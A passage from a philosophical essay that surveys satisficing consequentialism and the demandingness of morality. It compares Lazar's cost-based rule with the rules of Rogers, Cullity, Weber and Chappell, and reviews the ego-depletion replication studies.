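Some sacrifices also make an outcome worse in other ways. Instead of sharing a windfall equally, an agent might take less so that everyone else could have a little more, which would make the distribution unequal. Lazar would still permit this, because the inequality depends entirely on her having less. He does not extend this to every loss that people accept willingly. Entering an exploitative relationship can be wrong because of the kind of relationship it is, even if all the losses fall on the person who chooses it.

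As it stands, clause (b) would let someone give up both legs to spare a stranger a headache. Lazar says anyone who thinks there are limits to permissible self-sacrifice could add them to the clause.

### The least one can do

Lazar illustrates clause (a) with a burning building that has three doors. Ten strangers are inside, and the agent is safe if she stays outside.

| Option | Lives saved | Cost to the agent |
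|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | none |
| Door A | 1 | none |
| Door B | 4 | moderate bruising |
| Door C | 10 | severe burns over the whole body |

She may not stay outside, because door A would save someone at no sacrifice to her. She may not choose door A, because door B would save the same person and three others, and moderate bruising is a reasonable sacrifice for three more lives. Door C would save another six people, but in Lazar's example the difference between bruises and severe burns is too great a sacrifice to be required of her, even for six lives. So she may choose door B. She may also choose door C, since no option is morally better, and doing so would go beyond her duty.

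Door B is therefore the least she can do, which Lazar defines as the morally best act that has a reasonable marginal cost compared with every morally worse alternative. Under COST, this minimum depends on how the options compare, whereas Jason Rogers's satisficing rule relies on a fixed level of good that Lazar calls arbitrary.

The answer can change if one door is locked. Suppose that a sacrifice is reasonable when others gain more than ten times as much, that each life is worth 1,000 units, and that the bruises are a loss of 20 and the burns a loss of 700. If the agent chose door C instead of door B, others would gain 6,000 and she would lose another 680. Ten times 680 is 6,800, so she may choose door B. If door B were locked, she would have to compare door C with door A. Others would gain 9,000 and she would lose 700. Ten times 700 is 7,000, so she would have to accept the burns. When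 door B is open, she may refuse them because she can save several people with only bruises.

### Compared with what?

The comparison between doors uses opportunity cost, which is what an act costs compared with the other available acts. Lazar's second version of his rule, COST*, instead uses production cost, which is what an act costs compared with doing nothing. He uses another burning building example to show that the two versions can give different results.

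This time the agent can save five people by suffering moderate burns, or save those five and five more by suffering the same burns and some light bruising. Assume that the burns are too much to require for saving five lives, and that the burns and bruises together are too much to require for saving ten.

| Option | Using opportunity cost | Using production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | permissible | permissible |
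| Save five | wrong | permissible |
| Save ten | permissible | permissible |

If cost is measured as opportunity cost, she compares saving ten with saving five. Saving ten adds only the bruises, which are reasonable to require for another five lives, so she is not permitted to save only five. If it is measured as production cost, she compares saving ten with staying outside. Saving ten then involves both the burns and the bruises, which is too much to require, so she is still permitted to save only five. Horton's case of a rescuer with two children to save raises the same problem.

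Production cost is better measured against how the agent would fare if she did nothing than against her situation before she acts. If she would suffer some of the loss whatever she did, counting that part as a cost of the rescue would be misleading.

Lazar does not choose between the two measures. He suspects, as Theron Pummer does, that conventional opinion favours production cost. If the only possible rescue had been to save five people and suffer serious burns, doing so would have been heroic, and it can seem odd that the act becomes wrong because a better one is available. Lazar thinks the truth is more complicated, but he objects that Portmore's rule settles the question without argument, since it always compares the available alternatives. Scheffler's inequality does the same, because C is the difference in cost between two acts the agent could do.

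Production cost has the same problem as self-sacrifice satisficing. If a loss of 50 is too much to require, COST* also permits Bradley's agent to choose the poor charity. Defenders of production cost therefore have to explain why a loss the agent will bear either way should excuse her from doing much more good.

*Supererogation and Optimisation* uses the name Symmetry for the view that the same standard applies before and after someone goes beyond her duty. On this view, if the agent would have to accept light bruising to save five people when nothing else was at stake, she must also accept it to save five more once she has decided to bear the burns. A view called Disconnection rejects this requirement.

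Symmetry fits the thought that the burns give her no reason to leave the second five behind. But combined with her permission to stay outside, it means she may let all ten people die but may not go in and save only five.

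## Combining a fixed level of good with a limit on cost

None of the rules in the last two sections depends on a fixed level of good. Scheffler's inequality, for example, gives the same result for a given cost and gain whether the beneficiary is miserable or already comfortable. A satisficer might think this leaves something out, since "good enough" originally described how well things turn out, not how much an agent has given up.

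In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka defends the fixed level with an example from Slote. Someone has had a good lunch and is not hungry, but she would enjoy one of the free chocolate bars nearby. A maximizer has to say that she acts wrongly if she doesn't get one. Hurka finds this implausible because she is already reasonably content. A bystander need not fetch her one either, but would have to cheer her up if she were miserable. In his view, we must do what we can to make people reasonably happy, but we have no duty to make them ecstatic.

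Hurka limits the claim to pleasure, contentment and similar goods. If achievement is good in itself and Bach could have reached the threshold for it with a small effort, a fixed level would free Bach from any duty to develop his talent further. Hurka thinks this duty applies to the most talented people at least as much as to anyone else. He also rejects a threshold set as a share of the best available outcome, because it would let someone end only some of a person's pain when they could end all of it at no cost.

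Hurka does not mention cost in his argument, and a fixed level with no other condition permits the agent on the couch to get up and destroy 80 units of good. A satisficer who wants to keep the level therefore has to add another condition.

### Cullity's suggestion

The philosopher Garrett Cullity suggested a combined rule to Bradley, without endorsing it. Bradley named it CSSALSC. An act is right if and only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

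- Its outcome is worth at least n, and every act with a better outcome is worse for the agent.
- No available act has a better outcome.

The agent on the couch may not interfere, since staying where she is would be better overall and no worse for her. Bradley's donor may not choose the poor charity either, since the excellent one would leave her no worse off. Chappell describes Cullity's view as roughly a version of Constrained Maximizing that measures burdens by welfare. The likeness is only rough because Cullity's rule sets no limit on cost.

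Bradley tested the rule, with n set to 20, on a case in which Jack can leave an envelope of money for a charity, keep it, or give it to Will.

| What Jack does | Value for Jack | Value for others | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it for the charity | 0 | 100 | 100 | permissible |
| Gives it to Will | 0 | 50 | 50 | wrong |
| Keeps it | 20 | 0 | 20 | permissible |

Keeping the money reaches n, and giving it to Will or leaving it for the charity would do more good but be worse for Jack, so he may keep it. Giving it to Will also reaches n, but leaving it for the charity would do more good and be no worse for Jack, so he must not give it to Will.

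Constrained Maximizing also forbids the gift to Will, and it too would let Jack keep the money if a loss of 20 were more than morality can require. Bradley objected to letting Jack keep it, because it did not seem right for Jack to prevent 100 units of benefit to other people for the sake of 20 for himself.

This fault differs slightly from the one Bradley had found in earlier versions of satisficing, which permitted gratuitous prevention of goodness. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, points out that for Bradley an act is gratuitous when the agent does it for no reason. Jack has a reason, though a poor one, so Rogers calls what Jack does an inappropriate prevention of goodness. He understood Bradley to be asking for a satisficing rule that permits neither kind.

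The verdict on Jack also changes with n. If n were 21, he would have to leave the money for the charity, even though neither his loss nor the charity's gain would be any different. It is hard to see why any excuse his loss gives him should disappear when n is 21.

### Rogers's rule

Rogers starts from the fixed level of good and adds conditions. He first requires that the situation after the act be at least as good as it was before. This prevents an agent from damaging a good situation and arguing that it is still good enough, but Rogers found a counterexample. Smith eats a cookie and so stops a better outcome that was already going to happen, in which he would have had the same pleasure and other people would have had more. The situation is no worse than it was before, yet Smith had no good reason to eat the cookie.

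Cullity's condition would handle Smith's case but not Jack's. Rogers solves this by measuring the agent's loss against how well off she was before she acted. Jack did not have the 20 units before he picked up the envelope, so leaving it behind is not a sacrifice. Rogers rejected an intermediate version of the rule that excused an agent whenever the better act would lower her welfare at all. He required the loss to be significant compared with what is at stake. He admits that he has no precise method for deciding when a loss is significant, and that such judgements will be largely intuitive.

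In the final version, which *Accommodating Options* quotes, there is a number n such that an act is right if and only if it either maximizes utility or meets all three of these conditions:

1. The situation after the act is worth at least n.
2. The situation after the act is worth at least as much as the situation before it.
3. For every better alternative, either the agent would end up significantly worse off than she was before, or the outcome would not be appreciably better.

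Condition 1 rules out outcomes that are too poor, and condition 2 rules out making things worse. Condition 3 rules out doing less good when doing more would require little sacrifice from the agent. It rules out the choices of Smith and Jack, and it forbids Mulgan's Mary to shoot Bob, because she can throw the heavy sandbag at little or no sacrifice. Because maximizing is always permitted, the agent always has a permissible option, even if none of her options reaches n.

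The last part of condition 3 covers cases like Trent's, which is close to Hurka's example of the chocolate bar. Trent is relaxing on a bench and could walk to a snack stand for a candy bar. He would lose no welfare by going, so he cannot appeal to a sacrifice. But Rogers thinks that whether an outcome is "appreciably" better depends partly on the energy the act takes. The candy bar would give Trent so little pleasure that, given the effort of getting up, walking to the stand and asking for it, the outcome would not be appreciably better, so he may stay on the bench.

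If someone insists that the outcome would still be appreciably better, Rogers replies that Trent should then get the candy bar, since a duty to do so would not demand too much of him. This reply abandons Hurka's position, which excuses the person who has had lunch because she is already content. Rogers instead excuses Trent because the extra pleasure is too small to be worth the walk.

Cullity and Rogers both make reaching n one of several conditions that a less-than-best act must meet. Without that condition, their rules would permit every act they now permit and some others. The agent is therefore excused only by her loss or by the small size of the improvement, and that excuse no longer holds if the outcome falls below n.

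Rogers's way of measuring loss has a drawback too. Suppose that n is 50 or less and that Bradley's donor may keep her money because giving it to the excellent charity would leave her significantly worse off than before. Rogers's rule then also permits her to give it to the poor charity, because the total is still 50 afterwards and the only better act is the gift to the excellent charity, which Rogers has already agreed is too great a sacrifice. Cullity's rule correctly forbids the gift to the poor charity because it compares the two gifts with each other, but the same method lets Jack keep the envelope, which Rogers's rule correctly forbids.

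Jack's case may be the less reliable of the two. Keeping the money seems wrong perhaps partly because it was never his, and a rule that weighs only costs and benefits captures that poorly.

Mulgan's doubt about whether such rules are consequentialist applies here too. Rogers replies that the fact that an agent has borne a cost is itself an outcome of her act, so a consequentialist theory of value can include it. But if the theory gives it more weight than the same cost to someone else, it can no longer rank outcomes the same way from everyone's point of view.

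### Lazar's objections

Lazar thinks that Rogers improved on earlier forms of satisficing, but objects that the rule turns too many private mistakes into moral wrongs. A man who is late for a presentation rushes his gym session, lifts with poor form and tears a muscle. He has made the situation worse, and lifting properly would have been better both for him and overall, so he has acted wrongly under Rogers's rule. If he knew the risk, he is presumably also to blame and should feel guilty. Lazar thinks he should feel stupid instead, unless the injury also prevents him from doing something he owes to other people.

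In an appendix, Rogers offers a looser version of the rule, following a suggestion by Earl Conee. It still requires the best act when the alternative would make things appreciably worse, so it would not excuse a bad tear. Changing n would not help either. Cullity's rule and Constrained Maximizing also imply that the man acted wrongly, if burdens are losses of welfare, because lifting properly would not have reduced his welfare. These rules go wrong because they all count an agent's own welfare among the goods he has a duty to promote. Lazar's COST avoids this by letting people give up their own interests.

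His next example is more relevant to the fixed level. Someone can take a holiday alone in either Fiji or Belgium. Both trips would leave him better off than he is now, and both reach n, but he would enjoy Fiji appreciably more. Going there involves no sacrifice, so Rogers's rule requires him to choose Fiji, even though the holiday is only for himself.

Now suppose he can go to Fiji or pay for a friend to go to Belgium. The friend would enjoy Belgium, but appreciably less than he himself would enjoy Fiji. On this view, paying for the friend is wrong, because going to Fiji would produce more good and leave him no worse off than he was before. Lazar allows that it might be wrong to give up an enormous benefit so that someone else can have a trivial one. But the difference in benefits here is much smaller, and it would be odd for him to feel guilty about paying for his friend's trip.

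A fixed level with no other condition would have permitted both trips to Belgium, since both are good enough. That was the attraction of Hurka's view. Rogers loses this advantage because he no longer treats reaching n as sufficient. If he did, he would have to permit Smith to eat the cookie.

Lazar's third objection is that Rogers's rule uses one n for every choice, so in some situations no option reaches it, and the agent must then maximize, however much she loses. Suppose n is 60, and she can save either her own life, for a total of 40, or a stranger's, for a total of 41. She must die so that the stranger can live. This is exactly the demand that satisficing was meant to soften, and the rule still imposes it in the worst situations. Hurka had noted that, with fixed levels in general, satisficing requires as much as maximizing when the situation is far below the level and will stay there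 whatever the agent does.

A defender could let n fall in such situations, but would then need a way to decide how far. Lazar's last complaint is that Rogers doesn't explain where n comes from. Lazar doesn't object in principle to a theory with a threshold, provided it includes a way to find the threshold, as COST does. Rogers also needs a standard for significant losses and another for appreciable improvements. Chappell calls Rogers's additions "epicycles" and prefers a simpler solution.

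### Several rules on one set of options

The disagreements between these rules are easier to see if we apply them all to one agent with four options. "Good" is the total value of the outcome, counting her own loss, and "cost" is how much worse off she would be than if she did nothing.

| Option | Good | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| P (do nothing) | 40 | 0 |
| Q | 55 | 8 |
| R | 70 | 15 |
| S | 100 | 40 |

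Let n be 60 and the ceiling be 10. Cullity's rule forbids P and Q because neither reaches 60. It permits R because the only better option is worse for the agent, and it permits S because S is best. The least she can lose while acting rightly is therefore 15, which is above the ceiling. Cullity's rule has no ceiling, so its verdicts would be the same if she lost 35 by choosing R.

Constrained Maximizing permits Q, which is the best she can do at a cost of 10 or less, and also R and S. It forbids only P. The fixed level doesn't affect these verdicts.

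A satisficer could also combine the two numbers so that the ceiling overrides the level. The agent would have to reach 60 if she could do so within the ceiling, and otherwise do the best she can within it. This needs an efficiency condition as well, to prevent waste. An act is then permissible if and only if:

- no better act costs the agent the same or less; and
- either the act reaches n, or no better act falls within the ceiling.

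This view, the capped level, is the same as Constrained Maximizing except that the agent can also satisfy the last condition with an act that reaches n. It therefore permits Q too.

With only these four options, the capped level and Constrained Maximizing agree, because no option within the cost ceiling does 60 units of good. They disagree once we add T, which does 80 units of good at a cost of 9, and U, which does 62 at a cost of 5.

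| Rule | Permitted with P, Q, R and S | Permitted when T and U are added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | S | S |
| Fixed level with no other condition | R, S | U, T, R, S |
| Cullity's rule | R, S | U, T, S |
| Rogers's rule | R, S | T, S |
| Constrained Maximizing | Q, R, S | T, S |
| Capped level | Q, R, S | U, T, S |

In the row for Rogers, a loss of more than 10 counts as significant and all the differences in good count as appreciable. His rule is then as strict as Cullity's about the first four options and as strict as Constrained Maximizing about all six. We would expect this if n can only remove permissions, since Rogers keeps n and also requires the agent to make small sacrifices for appreciable gains.

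Adding T makes R wrong under every rule in the table except the fixed level alone, because T does more good than R and costs the agent less. Adding T does not affect S, which remains the best act.

The disagreement about U is the one that matters for satisficing. Constrained Maximizing requires at least T, because T is better than U and falls within the ceiling. The capped level lets the agent choose U, because 62 is good enough. The good she achieves with U excuses her from a further sacrifice that morality could otherwise require. With a ceiling of 10, a limit on cost alone would not give this result.

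### Whether the extra permission is worth having

By choosing U over T, the agent saves herself 4 units of cost but gives up 18 units of good overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 18 units are. Hurka would say she has no duty to provide them if they are extra enjoyment for people who are already content. But if they are relief for someone in severe pain, it is very hard to see why a total of 62 should excuse her.

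Sixty-two units might be spread evenly among comfortable people, or it might be the sum of several excellent lives and one terrible one, and the total is the same in both cases. Hurka's examples are about how well off particular people are, so they support a level that each person should reach more than a level for the outcome as a whole. Setting a level for each person would answer part of the objection, but Hurka would still face the problem of Bach, for whom he thinks no level of achievement is enough.

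Weber argues that the mistake is to put a threshold on only one of the two things that matter. A threshold of good makes a rule insensitive to cheap improvements above it, as with U and T. A ceiling on cost makes a rule insensitive to very valuable improvements that lie just beyond it. His alternative, ratio satisficing utilitarianism, puts the threshold on the relation between the two. An act is permissible if and only if no better act is equally or less burdensome, and no better but more burdensome act has a high enough value of

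(extra good) ÷ (extra burden)

Weber acknowledges that this has the same structure as Scheffler's inequality when burdens are losses of welfare. The extra good is what remains after subtracting the agent's loss, so a threshold of 4 corresponds to a multiplier of 5. But Weber means the ratio as an account of when blame is fitting, and does not derive it from a special weight for the agent's interests.

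With a threshold of 4, all four of the original options are permissible. Moving from P to Q, for instance, gains 15 units of good for 8 units of cost, a ratio of less than 2. When T and U are available, she must choose T or S. Moving from U to T gains 18 units of good for only 4 units of cost, a ratio of 4.5, so U is wrong. Weber's rule thus lets her do nothing when every improvement has a high cost relative to the good it adds, and requires more of her when an improvement adds a lot of good at little cost.

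A limit on the ratio of burden to gain also handles some of the cases that make a fixed level of good attractive. Constrained Maximizing has the unwelcome result that an agent must accept any burden up to the ceiling for a tiny gain. A fixed level prevents this only once the outcome is good enough. A ratio limit prevents it even when the situation is still far from good, without excusing the agent from producing large gains at little burden to herself.

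The ratio does not reflect how well off people already are, which was Hurka's concern. Suppose that taking the spare bouquet to an elderly neighbour would cost Weber's man 1 unit and benefit her by 6. With a threshold of 4, he must go whether she is miserable or content. A fixed level of good for each person would let him stay home if she is content. But a utilitarian who wants that result can largely achieve it by giving more weight to benefits for badly off people, so that six units of pleasure for a contented neighbour may be too little to require the walk.

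This weighting cannot reproduce the permission to leave a costless improvement undone, because as long as benefits to contented people count for something, the agent must provide them when doing so costs her nothing. Hurka would disagree with this requirement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a case, the costless button, as an objection to satisficing. The capped level also requires her to press the button, because its efficiency condition rules out any act that does less good without reducing the agent's cost.

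## Effort instead of welfare as the measure of burden

The rules so far mostly measure a burden by how much welfare the agent loses. Chappell thinks this is a mistake and that the burden that matters is effort, or willpower. He means the effort of getting oneself to the gym, not the physical effort of lifting the weights.

### Willpower Satisficing

Chappell calls his theory Willpower-Satisficing Consequentialism. It is Constrained Maximizing with willpower as the burden. Let U(A) be the total utility that an act A produces, e(A) the willpower it takes, and X the effort ceiling. A is permissible if and only if

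U(A) ≥ U(B) for every available act B with e(B) ≤ X or e(B) ≤ e(A)

The agent must do at least as much good as she could with a certain amount of willpower, X. If she exerts more than X, she must do the most good she can with that larger amount. X varies with the person and the situation, and Chappell sets it by how much effort the agent would need to show adequate moral concern.

The rule does not require an agent to try hard. If the best act is easy, she must do it, and she gets no credit for choosing a harder act that does less good. Her own welfare counts as part of U, like anyone else's, but it does not affect how much morality can require of her. She must accept even a ruinous loss if doing so leads to the best outcome and takes little willpower.

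The table below compares an effort ceiling of 10 with a cost ceiling of 20 in three situations based on Chappell's examples. In each, the worse act takes no effort, and cost is relative to that act.

| Better act | Net gain in good | Cost to her | Effort | With a cost ceiling | With an effort ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate part of her savings | 100 | 40 | 25 | she may refuse | she may refuse |
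| Leave an accidental donation alone | 100 | 40 | 3 | she may cancel it | she must leave it |
| Go to the gym | 5 | none | 15 | she must go | she may stay home |

### Giving deliberately and giving by accident

Chappell first argues for counting willpower by comparing two cases of the same donation. In the first, someone could save many lives by giving part of her savings to charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, but she has never seriously considered anything like it. In the second, she has scheduled the payment while sleepwalking. She has dreamed about the idea and it has become more familiar, and when she wakes up she only has to not cancel the payment.

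She would lose the same amount of money in both cases, but Chappell thinks the deliberate donation is more demanding because it requires her to act against her habits and her idea of herself.

This seems right, but cost may also explain it. The deliberate donation costs her the money, compared with doing nothing. Leaving the scheduled payment alone is doing nothing, so its production cost is zero. A cost ceiling based on production cost would give the same verdicts as Chappell's effort ceiling.

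Chappell describes a variation that separates the two explanations. Suppose another person would find it just as hard to leave the payment alone as to donate deliberately. The production cost of leaving it alone is still zero, but Chappell thinks requiring this person to do so would be just as demanding as requiring the deliberate donation. In his view, the difference between doing and allowing matters here only because people usually find it easier not to intervene.

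This variation is a better test than the original pair, but the intuition about it is weaker. If someone lies awake struggling not to cancel a payment that will save many lives, we would certainly say that she finds it hard, but it is less obvious that this difficulty makes it permissible for her to cancel.

### Exercise

The second argument is about things that are hard but good for the person who does them. Regular exercise may benefit a lazy person overall and still feel like a burden, because forming the habit takes willpower. If burdens were only losses of welfare, it is unclear what the burden would be.

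Someone who measures burden by welfare could say that exercise is unpleasant at the time, and that this short-term loss of welfare makes it feel burdensome. Chappell replies that lazy people may be reluctant to exercise even when they know they will feel better as soon as they start. He accepts that exerting willpower may be slightly unpleasant, but doubts that such a small loss could explain how burdensome the exercise seems.

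Marcel van Ackeren defends the standard view in *How Morality Becomes Demanding* (2018). He argues that difficulty can make a requirement more demanding, but only because it leads to further costs. Chappell's lazy man is a problem for this view if going to the gym would make him better off in every respect. Van Ackeren would then have to find some cost in the struggle itself large enough to explain the burden.

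Brian McElwee takes a position between the two. He separated difficulty from cost in *What Is Demandingness?* (2016), and in *Cost and Psychological Difficulty* (2023) he argues that psychological difficulty is a second aspect of demandingness, which matters in a way that welfare costs cannot fully explain. He uses it to explain why people may favour themselves over others, their loved ones over strangers, and their short-term good over their long-term good. The last is especially hard to explain by cost, because the person who gives up the short-term good is the one who later benefits.

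The exercise example shows that something can feel burdensome without making the person worse off, but it doesn't show that this kind of burden limits what morality can require. Someone could agree that going to the gym is a struggle and still think that such a struggle doesn't excuse anyone from a moral requirement.

However, the example shows that a cost ceiling has an odd result. As the table shows, it makes staying home morally wrong, because going to the gym would benefit the agent at no cost. An effort ceiling avoids this result only when going takes enough effort. Under Chappell's rule, someone who could easily floss but doesn't still acts wrongly, whereas Lazar's COST lets people neglect their own interests even when looking after them is easy.

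### The reply to Sobel

Sobel asked why Joe's loss of a kidney should matter more than Sally's loss of her life. Chappell accepts that comparing costs does not help Joe. In his 2016 blog post *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?*, he described supposedly moderate views of charity as extremely costly for the worst off.

His third argument is that willpower can explain why people still call those views less demanding. A moderate view allows poor people to suffer but does not require them to do anything difficult, whereas a maximizing theory requires difficult things of wealthy people. On this account, demandingness concerns what a theory requires people to do, so leaving someone without help does not count as a demand on that person.

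The explanation works best when the person who goes without help has no difficult choice to make. It works less well for Sobel's other patient, who will die unless she takes a kidney without its owner's consent. Ordinary morality forbids this, and she might need far more willpower to obey than a rich person needs to make a donation. So ordinary morality also requires great willpower of some people, and we do not usually conclude that they are exempt.

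The argument also does not clearly favour effort over cost. McElwee, in *Demandingness objections in ethics*, argues that the relevant costs are those a theory requires agents to bear, which already excludes Sally's death. Measuring willpower has the advantage of excluding her loss without a separate rule, because only someone who has to do something needs to exert it. But Sobel could still ask why the strain on Joe's will should matter more than Sally's life.

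### Whether difficulty is a reason to refuse

G. A. Cohen gave a different argument against relying on willpower. He asked whether an argument of Thomas Nagel's could defend wealthy people who believe in equality but do not give their money away. Nagel had argued, in reply to Robert Nozick, that the state should redistribute money instead of leaving it to private charity. He thought the state may tax people for the sake of the poor, but that expecting them to give the same amount voluntarily makes "excessive demands on the will".

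Cohen (2000), in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, replied by distinguishing cost from difficulty. The cost of an act is what the agent loses by doing it, together with any pain or unpleasantness. Its difficulty depends on how her abilities compare with the task. Threading a needle is difficult but need not be costly, while writing a large cheque is costly but easy. A cheque for $5,000 is easier to write than one for $3,445.66, even though it costs more.

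Cohen thought that a high enough cost could justify refusing to do something, but that difficulty alone could not, as long as the act was possible. He accepted that the two affect each other. The prospect of losing money can make a person reluctant to give it away, and overcoming that reluctance can be painful. But he thought the pain added only a small cost, which people exaggerate because they confuse it with the cost of losing the money. A donor can also avoid making the decision every month by setting up a standing order.

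Cohen illustrated this with a soldier whose comrade will die unless the soldier's foot is cut off. Cutting it off himself with a knife would be terribly hard. But if he only had to press a button, and a powered knife would remove the foot five minutes later, pressing the button himself would add little to the burden of losing the foot. Cohen thought giving money away was like pressing the button.

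This is a difficult example for Chappell's theory. If the soldier can press the button easily, an effort ceiling will not excuse him from giving up his foot, although it may excuse him from cutting it off by hand. He loses the foot in both cases, and that loss seems to be his main complaint. Chappell could reply that hardly anyone would find the button easy to press, because they would have to overcome their dread of losing the foot. That reply is plausible here, but less so when the button makes a bank transfer.

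Cohen did not rule out that difficulty might excuse someone's failure to do what he should have done, even though it could not justify that failure. Chappell ties permissibility to blame, so his argument may only need difficulty to excuse. In that case, the effort ceiling would not show that the person who keeps her money has a good reason to do so.

### Counting both

A measure of burden can count both effort and cost. Dana Nelkin, who works on moral responsibility, distinguishes two senses of "difficult", requiring a great deal of effort and requiring a great sacrifice of one's interests. Chappell mentions a hybrid view that gives both some weight, and says that much of his theory could be adapted to it. He prefers willpower alone partly because it avoids having to decide how to balance the two.

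The simplest hybrid adds them together:

burden = effort + k × cost

Suppose the ceiling on this combined burden is 20. Leaving the accidental donation alone takes 3 units of effort and costs 40. If k is 0.25, the burden is 13 and she must leave the payment in place. If k is 0.5, the burden is 23 and she may cancel it. There is no obvious way to decide which value of k is right.

A theory could avoid choosing k by setting separate ceilings on effort and cost and requiring an act only if it stays within both. For the efficiency condition, one act would count as no more burdensome than another only if it involved no more effort and no more cost. But each ceiling ignores the other burden. With the ceilings in the table, an agent could refuse an act that took 11 units of effort and cost nothing, but she would have to do one that took 10 and cost 20.

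Both versions of the hybrid also risk counting some things twice. If a struggle is unpleasant, the unpleasantness is already a loss of welfare. A defender of a hybrid has to count it only as effort or only as lost welfare, or explain why it should count as both.

### What effort is

A theory with an effort ceiling needs an account of what it is measuring. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an activity is difficult because it requires intense effort, and that what is difficult for one person may be easy for another. When the violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's caprices effortlessly, they are not difficult for him. Complex activities are usually difficult, but only because they usually take effort, and some, such as talking in one's native language, are easy.

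Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, objects that measuring difficulty by effort misses the difficulty that depends on skill. Olympic diving ranks dives by difficulty, and the ranking does not simply follow how much effort each dive takes. He argues that another kind of difficulty consists in a low probability of success for people in general. This kind may be important for judging achievements, but it seems less relevant to moral demands, where the question is how hard the act would be for the person who has to do it.

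Bradford tentatively suggests that effort may have no deeper explanation, but Hendrickx, in *Difficulty*, thinks psychology can provide one. He starts from cognitive control, the limited capacity people use to direct their attention, hold back impulses and carry out deliberate plans. On his view, a task's difficulty is proportional to the share of this capacity the agent would need to succeed by the least demanding means available. Picking up a glass is therefore not difficult for George just because he insists on using his feet when he could use his hands, but it would be difficult if he had no arms.

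This suits an effort ceiling, because an agent should not be able to escape a duty by choosing a needlessly hard way to do it. Hendrickx also suggests that making a mental effort is the same thing as using cognitive control, though he calls this speculative.

He applies the idea to burnout among healthcare workers who cannot stop thinking about their moral failures. In his view, the strain on their limited capacity explains their situation better than a loss of welfare does. But burnout is a stress disorder and plainly bad for the people who have it, so it is a less clear example of effort without cost than Chappell's lazy man.

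### Does willpower run down?

Chappell uses "willpower" to mean what psychologists discuss as "ego depletion". Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced that term in 1998 for the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Experimenters usually test this by giving one group a task that needs self-control and another group an easier version, then comparing how well both groups do on a second task.

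Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found an effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The estimate fell close to zero when another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

Three large projects have since tested the effect in many laboratories at once, with the methods and analyses registered in advance.

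| Laboratories | Participants | First task | Main result (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2,141 | A letter task with simple or complex rules | 0.04 |
| 36 | 3,531 | Crossing out letters, or writing a story | 0.06 |
| 12 | 1,775 | The Stroop task | 0.10 |

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, a project across 23 laboratories, reported a 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, questioned whether the task had depleted anyone. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist doing so, but the replication left out the habit-forming stage. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs also said, in a reply quoted in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, that they had felt pressured to suggest a method quickly.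 They promised to run their own replication.

Vohs then led the 36-laboratory project reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), using tasks that experts on depletion had proposed. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out letters and then worked on unsolvable geometric puzzles, and the researchers measured how long they persisted. In the other 16, people wrote a story with or without difficult instructions and then answered questions that called for careful estimation.

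The effect of 0.06 was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30, the hypothesis the team had chosen in advance. When the team put back the 30% of participants it had excluded under its registered criteria, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but the data were about equally likely under the two hypotheses.

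*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a small but significant effect across 12 laboratories. People first did the Stroop task, in which they must name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the colour the word names. They then did a task in which they had to look away from a sudden signal. The effect rose from 0.10 to 0.16 when the researchers removed people who might have been answering at random.

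Together, the three projects make it very unlikely that these tasks have an effect close to the one reported in the earlier published studies. However, Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the 36-laboratory study does not settle whether depletion exists.

Hendrickx says that the failed replications make Chappell's view of effort empirically questionable, but he acknowledges, as Chappell does in a footnote, that Chappell's claims about demandingness do not depend on ego depletion. Chappell's rule requires only that some acts take more willpower than others when the agent does them. The experiments tested whether exerting willpower on one task makes people worse at the next, and a task can be hard without having that effect.

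The results would matter more to someone who claimed to have used up her willpower on yesterday's good deeds. Chappell suggests that constant moral effort might become more mentally taxing over a lifetime, but experiments with two short tasks cannot test that.

### The opportunity-cost model

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013), Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation for why mental work feels hard that does not depend on willpower running out. People can use cognitive control for only a few things at once, so using it on one task means giving up using it on another. In their model, the mind compares the value of continuing with the value of its best alternative. As the alternative becomes more attractive, the feeling of effort grows and pushes the person to switch.

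This explains why it can be so hard to watch a moving clock for half an hour. The first minute is easy, but the task has little reward, and after a while the urge to check one's phone becomes hard to resist. On this model, the person could keep watching, but the feeling of effort signals that there may be something better to do.

The idea that felt effort results from weighing costs against benefits has lasted better than ego depletion. Hendrickx reports that current models, including those of Amitai Shenhav and colleagues, still use it, and that psychologists widely accept that the feeling helps people switch tasks. They also agree that cognitive control is limited, but are still investigating what limits it.

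The feeling of effort differs from effort itself. Hendrickx describes a patient with a brain lesion who felt no mental effort but still found mental tasks difficult and did no better at them than healthy people. Anyone who proposes an effort ceiling therefore has to specify whether it limits the use of cognitive control or the feeling that normally goes with it. Chappell defines the ceiling by how much willpower an act takes, but he also describes the burden as an emotional one, the feeling of being in conflict with what one ideally ought to do.

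Effort differs from cost even on the opportunity-cost model, because the feeling of effort reflects the mind's estimate of the value of what the agent would give up, and that estimate can be wrong. Chappell's lazy man feels a strong pull towards the sofa even though he would be happier at the gym, so going to the gym takes him a lot of effort despite having no real opportunity cost.

That reply creates another problem. If the feeling of effort is accurate, a cost ceiling already counts the loss it reflects. If it is inaccurate, someone could ask why a mistaken estimate should excuse her from saving lives. Chappell's best answer is probably that the feeling is hard to overcome whether or not the estimate is right. But that answer again makes effort look more like an excuse than a reason to think the easier act is better.

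### Adam's pill

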